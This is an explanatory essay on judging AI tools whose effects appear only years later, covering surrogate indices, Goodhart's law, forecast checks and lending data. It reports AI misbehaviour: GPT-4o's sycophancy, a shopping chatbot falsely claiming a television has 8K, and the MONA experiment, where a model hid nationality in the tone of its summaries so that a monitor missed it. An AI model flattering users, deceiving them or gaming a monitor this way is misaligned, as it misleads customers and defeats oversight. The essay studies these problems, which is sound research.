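An index also tends to look more certain than it is. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) reanalysed an HIV trial in which CD4 immune cell counts at week 20 could stand in for those at week 96. Assuming surrogacy made the standard error much smaller but changed the estimate substantially. The assumption was probably wrong, because patients with the same background and the same week-20 count still differed by about 37 cells at week 96, depending on their treatment. When the researchers used the week-20 count as extra information without assuming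 surrogacy, the estimate hardly changed and precision improved modestly. This method requires late results for some of the treated patients.

### How well the index has done in practice

We can't tell from a single success in California how often the method works. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials from development economics, with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. In the paper's preferred version, the index underestimated the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, nearly half of the average true effect of 0.105.

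One likely cause of the underestimate is that the early survey didn't measure every way the treatment affects the outcome. If deworming raises adult income by improving both schooling and social skills, and the survey measured only schooling, the index misses the income gained through social skills. Prediction models also pull their forecasts towards the average, which shrinks the predicted difference between the two groups.

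Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is safe only if the routes it leaves out affect the outcome in the same direction as the ones it measures, which seems to have been true in most of these trials but not for the heart drugs. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that the older records can also bias an index upwards. Suppose a bank used to give extra coaching every year to customers who had already received some. In its records, a good first year would then predict high wealth partly because of the later coaching, and the index would overstate the benefit of a tool offered without that later coaching.

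Models that predicted the final outcome more accurately didn't give less biased estimates of the treatment's effect, because an early measure can predict the final outcome very well even if the treatment doesn't change that measure. For example, a customer's salary this year may be an excellent predictor of her wealth at retirement, but an adviser can badly reduce her pension without affecting her salary. A bank therefore shouldn't trust a vendor's index only because it predicts wealth accurately.

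The index gives more precise estimates than the actual long-term results. Its standard errors were 52% as large on average, because it ignores much of the random variation in people's later lives. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that this added precision outweighs the bias only in trials with fewer than about 280 people, so waiting for the actual outcome would be more accurate in larger trials. Bernard and colleagues built each index from the same trial's control group, which made comparability easier to satisfy. A bank using records from another decade would probably do worse.

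*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It compared an index based on 14 days of data with the measured result after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the index performs. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right about as often. The launch decisions are more informative. The index selected 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the 63-day results. Of all the changes it selected, 79% also passed at 63 days, and none proved significantly harmful.

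Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable because shorter tests let a company run more tests. A company that catches 65% of its successes needs about 53% more tests to make up the loss, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This reasoning helps a company with many ideas to test, but not a pension fund that will choose one AI adviser and keep it for decades.

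The Netflix index's outcome was also easier to predict than most, because it was an average over 63 days and the first 14 of those days make up 22% of it.

### Do long-term effects often change sign?

If effects rarely change sign over time, an organisation can learn a lot from the early result even without a good index. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop on this question with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that sign reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers, for example, had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and couldn't find one.

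The participants did name some exceptions. Changes to content quality are the best documented, and Sigerson and colleagues collected several from company papers, articles and internal documents.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Users spent less time on it | After a year, they spent more time than the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality filters, including one for clickbait | After one month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
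| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |
| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In each case, the version that made people more active at first was the one they liked less in the end. Other exceptions were some pricing experiments and games that pressure players to spend money until they leave.

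Even when an effect keeps the same sign, its size can change enough to alter a decision. When the music service Pandora varied its number of advertisements, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Pinterest added a badge that raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. If a feature like this needed a 5% rise to cover its running costs, it would look profitable at first and lose money later.

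The experts' view is credible for the decisions they usually make, but those decisions have short horizons. Their standard problem was to predict daily users in six months from a week of data. Facebook's clickbait result was still positive after one month but negative after two years. An experiment of ordinary length would have missed the reversal, just as the lender's 12-month pilot missed the losses that began in month 25.

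The evidence also comes from a selected group of experiments. Companies tend to stop tests that show very large effects in either direction, and they run the longest tests on their most important changes. Microsoft's search counted a reversal only if both the early and late results were statistically significant, so it could have missed real ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

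A bigger limitation is that platforms mostly measure what benefits the platform. The later results in the table measure time and activity, which may not reflect what users gain. An AI adviser could keep customers loyal for 20 years while its fees reduce their pensions, and a measure of loyalty would stay positive throughout.

The rarity of results with the wrong sign is also more reassuring to a large platform than to its users or a smaller organisation. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. If 1% had the wrong sign, the company would make at least 100 mistakes a year, but thousands of good decisions could offset them. A bank that adopts one adviser for all its customers is making a single decision, so it has no others to offset a mistake.

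For these reasons, the workshop's participants still wanted some long experiments. Even one can show whether an index predicted correctly, for example by comparing users with a holdout. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without the tool. Participants also preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments rather than ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

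Across many weak experiments, chance alone creates a strong apparent link between early and late effects. If the group given a new feature happens to contain keener users, its early and late results will both look better, even if the feature does nothing. Shuffling users at random into fake experiments produces the same link. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same luck can't appear in both.

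An organisation also needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few have that many. Those experiments have to test the same kind of change that the index will be used to judge. An index learned from changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to ranking, so a bank shouldn't judge an investment adviser by an index learned from a chatbot that answers billing questions.

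### Goodhart's law

An index that works in old records can stop working once people try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about British monetary policy in 1975. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform then sends every user a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict who will stay.

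Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of an AI adviser whose true benefits have a standard deviation of 1. It measures each version with a proxy whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking version will score about 3.5 above average, but its true benefit will be only about 1.8 above average. The company has still chosen a good version but overestimates its benefit.

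Harm becomes likely when a version can score well on the early measure without improving the late outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a proxy for sales. Clicks predict sales well in records of informative advertisements, but a misleading headline attracts clicks from people who don't want to buy. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The more versions a company tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits whatever the measures miss. Training an AI model to maximise a proxy increases this risk because it involves a far larger search than a test of 100 versions.

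On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

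Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the other results were positive. Users' approval had already helped to shape the model, so a trial that relied on their approval was unlikely to reveal that it had become a bad proxy. An organisation that trains or tunes a tool on one proxy needs a different measure to evaluate it.

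OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings on flattery from that of the other changes. The flattery was also easy to catch because it is visible in a single conversation. If a financial adviser learned from the same kind of ratings to tell customers that their savings were on track when they weren't, the customers might not find out until they retired. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors were fairly satisfied even with a chatbot that steered them towards the worse provider.

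Users rate advice before they see its results, so a thumbs-up reflects how the advice sounds and what they expect from it. Some researchers have therefore tried showing people simulated consequences before asking for a rating.

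## Simulated outcomes, forecasts and consistency checks

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Ratings made before people know an answer's consequences are called foresight feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing them with hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing real or simulated consequences.

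### How false optimism earns a good rating

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's chatbot can see the specifications but she can't. A set with 8K is worth +1 to her and a set without it is worth −1. If she thinks the probability that a set has 8K is p, her expected value from buying it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A chatbot that admits the resolution isn't listed might leave p at 0.5, which gives an expected value of 0. A chatbot that falsely claims the set has 8K might raise p to 0.95, which gives an expected value of 0.9. She rates the false claim more highly although the television is the same, and training on her ratings then makes such claims more common.

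With hindsight feedback, the customer decides what to buy before she rates anything. She then learns whether the set has 8K from a world model, which predicts what happens next. If half of such sets lack 8K, the false claim now has an average value of 0, and the chatbot does better by pointing her to a set that definitely has it. The world model must make its predictions without access to the conversation, so that the chatbot can't make them more favorable by exaggerating, though they may still be wrong.

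This removes the reward for misleading the customer, but errors in the simulator can still reward bad advice. For example, if the simulator overestimates the returns on high-fee funds, a financial chatbot will learn to recommend those funds, even if it describes them honestly.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N periods changes the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one period. With yearly periods, γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the total discounted results of two pieces of advice can differ by at most 20 over all time. A ten-year simulation could miss up to 11.4 of that, and a 30-year one could still miss up to 4.1.

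### What happened in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that helped customers choose between three products. Customers who bought nothing scored 0, and those who bought something without the feature they needed scored −1. For everyone else, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large open model, played the customer, rated the conversations and simulated the outcomes.

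After training on foresight feedback, the smaller Llama-2-7B received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' true score was −0.71, so they would have done much better buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the simulator didn't have to be very good in this task.

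In one conversation, the options were two 8K televisions, priced at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 television with no resolution listed. The chatbot trained on foresight feedback told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 television.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, and each completed one shopping scenario with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

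| Average result | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop comparing the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and the tiny gap favoured the worse one. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the true score among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback (p = 0.0005), but there was no clear relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). This fits Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once it is used as a target.

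Hindsight feedback can also miss the outcome of an option the customer didn't choose. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but had no way to learn that a suitable machine cost $180 less. A shop can fix this by revealing the details of every product, but a lender can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

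The study with people shows that they change their ratings once they know the facts, but not that a simulator can supply those facts when they are hard to predict, because participants saw the true specifications and the session took about five minutes. A simulator for a pension adviser would have to predict decades of wages, markets and family events. The chatbots were also small models released in 2023 and 2024, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current systems.

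### Training on an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go in the opposite direction and keep outcomes out of the training signal. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for every reward that follows, so a model can learn to set up a later reward in a way that its designers never intended. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Their alternative changes what the model maximises when it chooses an action at step i:

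ordinary training: rewardᵢ + γ rewardᵢ₊₁ + γ² rewardᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A model trained this way can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

One of their experiments used made-up loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised it for any mention of nationality. Gemini then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time.

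Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It summarised the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left. The monitor almost never flagged these summaries. Under MONA, the first step was not rewarded for the accuracy of the later decision, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

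Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on a simulated outcome. A frozen model finished each application, and the quality of its decision determined the reward for the summary. Training soon led the model to convey nationality again. This is direct evidence that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking. The feedback was accurate about the consequences, because nationality did predict the right answer in that artificial data. But the outcome didn't reflect the rule against using nationality, and a real lender's repayment records wouldn't either.

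### Where the two methods disagree

The *MONA* paper accepts that Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback targets flattery, where a single answer earns an undeserved reward. But it argues that foresight feedback, combined with other remedies for flattery, will be safer for future systems that are more capable than people. MONA alone wouldn't stop the false claim about the television because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, their model still gains by making a rater expect a good result.

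MONA also has a drawback, because the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems.

The two papers disagree partly because they have different raters in mind. In Liang and colleagues' shop example, the rater is a customer who knows only what the chatbot told her. An overseer could read the specification sheet and catch the lie before anyone bought anything. Farquhar and colleagues would even let the overseer commission research or open a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. Such an independent check seems better than simulation whenever the relevant facts are already available, as a fund's fees are. Simulation improves on it only when it can predict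 consequences that a well-informed checker can't, and the AI may then learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

An experiment could settle more of this by including both kinds of temptation, for example by letting an AI adviser oversell a fund and also write the client notes that determine its later grade. Researchers could train one version on clients' immediate ratings, another on a well-informed overseer's foresight and a third on simulated consequences, then compare them on client outcomes that none was trained on. Neither paper includes such a test. The results would favour hindsight if the version trained on the overseer's foresight oversold more, and foresight if the version trained on simulated consequences manipulated the notes.

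Both methods also depend on the quality of the predictions. In a toy grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's predictions and still got good behaviour by letting training look a few steps ahead. An overseer who was always wrong in the same direction would be a more serious problem than random noise, because training would teach the model the same mistake.

### How well people forecast over decades

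There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019), and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to score and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The full review, on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds that a government agency may stop measuring something reliably before the forecast falls due. A town that makes a precise forecast of its flood damage in 2056 could therefore have no reliable figure to compare it with.

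One unusual dataset avoids most of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or particular borders would change.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

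| Average Brier score over all horizons | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the overall base rate | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

The last row shows the score of someone who knew in advance how often such events would occur and gave that figure every time. People beat that score on both topics, so 25-year forecasts aren't always worthless. But expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Border forecasts also got worse faster as the horizon grew, with the average score rising by about 0.005 per extra year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Between a 5-year and a 25-year forecast, that adds up to 0.10 for borders and 0.04 for nuclear weapons.

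The success in forecasting nuclear weapons status is based on little data. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the evidence as too weak for sweeping conclusions. But they found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, with the largest gains at 25 years.

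Their data also show that people tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little. Someone who makes this mistake with a levee that has a 2% chance of being breached each year would underestimate the 45% chance of a breach over a 30-year mortgage.

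A good record may also reflect a calm period. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average estimate of 5% for the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been, the others would have scored better, though both groups would have done very badly. Likewise, a forecaster who understates the risk of floods or bank failures will look skilled until one happens.

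### Testing AI forecasters on the past

No language model has a forecasting record spanning decades, because even one released in 2023 has had only about three years for its forecasts to be tested. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) cites work from that year suggesting that forecasting systems built on language models could rival human forecasters on sites such as Metaculus. Such results provide little evidence about accuracy over decades.

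Researchers can save time with a backtest, which tests the model on past events, but the model's training data may already contain the answers. Suppose a model's Brier score on unfamiliar questions is 0.20, but its training data included the answers to 30% of the test questions and it gets a perfect score of 0 on those. Its measured score will be 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14, and it may appear to beat human forecasters who scored 0.17 without seeing any answers. Such leakage is hard to rule out when the developer doesn't disclose the training data.

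Answers can also leak through web search, because a page first published before the event may have been edited afterward. Questions that researchers write from news articles can give answers away too. Most of the true answers are "yes", because articles usually report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model swap key details in the questions, such as the people or places involved.

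They also used only questions about events that happened after every tested model's training data ended. This prevents the simplest kind of leak, but all the questions had answers by August 2024, so the test covered only a few months. A fair 25-year backtest in 2026 would need a model trained on nothing written after 2001. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 2001 doesn't remove what it learned about the 2008 financial crisis.

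Live tests avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In the paper that introduced ForecastBench, a live test launched in 2024, expert human forecasters were more accurate than the best model. Models have improved much since, so that ranking may no longer hold. Researchers have also begun to use language models to write and check new questions, which makes larger live tests practical. But even a large test can't score forecasts about 2056 until then.

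### Forecasts that contradict each other

People can check whether a forecaster's predictions are consistent with each other even when they can't tell whether any of them is right. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it traded at those prices, a trader could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party won. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever won.

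Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency, which is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the formula is:

inconsistency = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When p and q add up to 1, the result is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check, and forecasts of 60% and 60% give 0.04. The same error gives a larger result when the event is rare. Forecasts of a 1% chance that a levee is breached and an 89% chance that it holds miss a total of 100% by 10 points, just as 50% and 60% do, but the result is 0.057, more than five times as large.

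The most informative checks involved conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a recession, and a 50% chance that more than 5% of a bank's loans default if there is one, the chance of both should be 15%. A forecaster who says 25% has made a mistake, but the check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They used eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from forecasting websites and questions based on news articles. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means that inconsistency predicts inaccuracy well.

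| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the best result from ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates how well that check would work on other forecasters. In the news questions, forecasters who did better on the second check were, if anything, less accurate. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, and error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The combined checks were only slightly more informative than the exam, at least on this measure of inconsistency.

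The correlation also doesn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to reduce contradictions between them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used in the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks perfectly, even though its forecasts are useless. If developers train a model to pass consistency checks, the checks could therefore stop being a useful warning and become another bad proxy.

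Consistency checks are most useful for finding faults. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite in the website questions. A model that contradicts itself this often shouldn't guide a 30-year plan, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy over a longer horizon.

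### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a higher score.

Suppose a bank asks 100 loan officers whether a new product will have a default rate above 10%. If 30% say yes but the officers predicted on average that 15% would, each officer who said yes scores log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. Each officer who said no scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, because "no" was less common than predicted (70% compared with 85%). The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so that people with an unpopular view expect it to be more common than others do. Under Prelec's assumptions, each person gets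 the best expected score by answering honestly, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters just for predicting the forecasts of others. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, explains why this might produce accurate forecasts. If several teams can't communicate and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

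In a randomised study, forecasters using this method were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but the comparison could only use questions whose answers became known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for topics such as long-range scenarios and the likely effects of policies.

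Reciprocal scoring can discourage people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose public evidence puts the chance that a sea wall fails by 2070 at 30%, but one engineer has seen test results that raise it to 60%. If she expects everyone else to say 30%, she gets the best score by saying 30% too. Publishing the test results would remove this incentive, so the method works best when forecasters have the same evidence and differ mainly in how carefully they use it.

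### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose every forecaster believes a levee has a 1% chance of being breached each year, when the true figure is 3%. They all calculate a 26% chance of a breach within 30 years and a 74% chance of none. These numbers add up to 100% and combine the yearly risks correctly, so they pass the consistency checks. The forecasters also predict each other's answers perfectly. But the true chance of a breach in that period is 60%, and a forecaster who gave that figure would be just as consistent but would get the worst score for agreement with the others.

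Adding forecasters doesn't help much. If each forecast contains a shared error b and an independent error with standard deviation s, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. With a shared error of 34 percentage points, as here, and an independent error of 20 points, a single forecast is typically off by about 39 points, and the average of 100 forecasts by about 34. Prelec's method can reward a well-informed minority, but there isn't one here.

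AI can make shared errors more likely, because many language models are trained on much of the same text. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, one model served as the customer, the judge and the world model, so a factual error about televisions could have affected all three roles without producing a contradiction.

Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the group, but not always the final outcome of the decision in question. For example, if 200 similar levees each have a 1% chance of being breached every year, about 20 breaches should occur in ten years. At 3%, there should be about 60, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The town could find the mistake well before its own levee failed, as long as the other levees were similar enough. Lenders and investment firms have many more comparable cases to learn from, and some are now old enough for their outcomes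 to be known.

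## Long-run results of AI-assisted financial decisions

A consumer lender has thousands of finished loans to learn from, but they all went to applicants it accepted, a problem known as selective labels. The lender has to guess how the applicants it refused would have behaved, which credit analysts call reject inference.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

The crudest way to label rejected applicants is to assume that all of them would have defaulted. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict the risk of the rejected ones, and labels those above a cutoff as defaults. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk. If 10% of the accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the analyst might assume 15% for the rejected ones and label a random 15% of them as defaults. She can't check the 15% figure because the rejected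 applicants have no repayment outcomes to compare it with.

Reweighting leaves out rejected applicants and makes some accepted ones count for more. If the lender accepted 20 of the 100 applicants in a band, each of the 20 counts five times. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that this method assumes the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the applicant. Suppose loan officers turn away people with a court judgment for unpaid debt, but the model's data don't include these judgments. Accepted applicants will then be safer than rejected ones who look identical in the data, and reweighting won't correct for that difference.

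Heckman's two-stage method is meant to account for hidden reasons like this by modelling the decision to accept alongside repayment. A lender can also buy credit bureau records that show how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. This isn't realistic for every lender, and the records don't show how people refused by every lender would have repaid.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on small loans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way and 66% of those in the random sample.

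The table shows how models trained with each method performed on the random sample. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants who looked safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
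|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume all would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-stage Heckman | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely improved on ignoring rejected applicants. The best one, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, labels only some of the rejected applicants. It skips those who closely resemble accepted applicants, because they add little information, and those who are very different, because guesses about them would be unreliable.

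Assuming that every rejected applicant would default did so badly because many of them would have repaid. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants default, then 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would default and roughly one in five would repay.

Selective labels distorted the lender's estimates of its model's performance more than they harmed the model itself. In a simulation, estimates based on accepted applicants put the share of new loans that would go bad at about 1%, when the true figure was 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues' method assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome based on the lender's existing risk scores, tests the new model on all applicants, and averages the results over many repetitions. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. It worked less well in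 the simulation, where estimates of the share of bad loans were still off by about 9 percentage points.

The paper estimates that better evaluation is worth $29 per loan and better training $3, for an average loan of $375. The $29 looks too high, because the paper also reports a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a loan of that size. But the ranking seems right, because a lender that expects only 1% of its loans to go bad will accept far too many people.

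### What a random sample costs

Kozodoi and colleagues could rank these methods only because Monedo had lent to people at random. When loans are approved at random, the lender's reasons for refusing people don't affect who gets a loan, so researchers don't have to guess those reasons. With 1,967 loans, the margin of error on the share that go bad is about 2 percentage points.

We can estimate the price from the paper's formula for profit:

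expected profit = A × [(1 + i)(1 − PD × LGD) − 1]

A is the amount lent, i is the interest rate, PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the debt that the lender loses after a default. The paper assumes a $375 loan at 17.33% interest, based on the US market for small loans, and uses an LGD of 50% in its central case. If Monedo would normally accept 30% of applicants, those it would reject have a PD of about 78%, and the lender loses about $107 on average on each loan to them. About 1,377 of the 1,967 random approvals would have gone to such people, for a total loss of roughly $147,000.

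If the sample led the lender to the best training method, worth $3 per loan, the lender would recover this loss after about 50,000 loans, which is reasonable for a large lender but unrealistic for a small one. A lender can reduce the cost by approving, say, 10% of applicants just below its cutoff and 1% of those far below it, then counting each approved applicant in the second group ten times as heavily as one in the first. The estimates for the riskiest applicants will be less precise, but the lender was unlikely to lend to them anyway.

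A random sample also doesn't shorten the feedback delay. The lender still has to wait for these loans to be repaid or default, and it needs a new sample when its applicants change.

A default can harm the borrower as well as the lender. Someone who would have been refused but gets a loan by chance and then defaults may find it harder to borrow for years.

### When a loan leaves the borrower worse off

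Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of what lending does to borrowers. In their main example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in a borrower's credit score is zero when p, the chance of repayment, is two-thirds. Below that, a loan lowers borrowers' scores on average. Some of Monedo's random approvals went to people with about a 22% chance of repaying, who would lose about 100 points on average if the same figures applied to them.

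The lender has its own break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the chance of repayment must be above 80% for it to profit on average. If it loses ten times as much, the chance must be above about 91%. In both cases the lender is stricter than the borrower's interests require. It would refuse someone with a 75% chance of repaying, even though the loan would raise that person's score by about 19 points on average.

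A lender pursuing only profit therefore won't lower borrowers' average score, as long as its loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the same ratio for the borrower's score. Liu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, but it can fail for expensive loans. On the $375 loan at 17.33%, the lender earns $65 if the borrower repays and loses $155 if she defaults, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment, just above the two-thirds at which her expected score stays the same. At 25% interest, it earns $94 or loses $141, and breaks even at 60%. A borrower with a 62% chance of repaying is then profitable, although the loan lowers her expected score by about 10 points. This assumes that the higher rate doesn't itself cause defaults, which would lower her expected score further. A model trained to maximise profit would approve the loan, and the harm to the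 borrower wouldn't appear in the lender's accounts.

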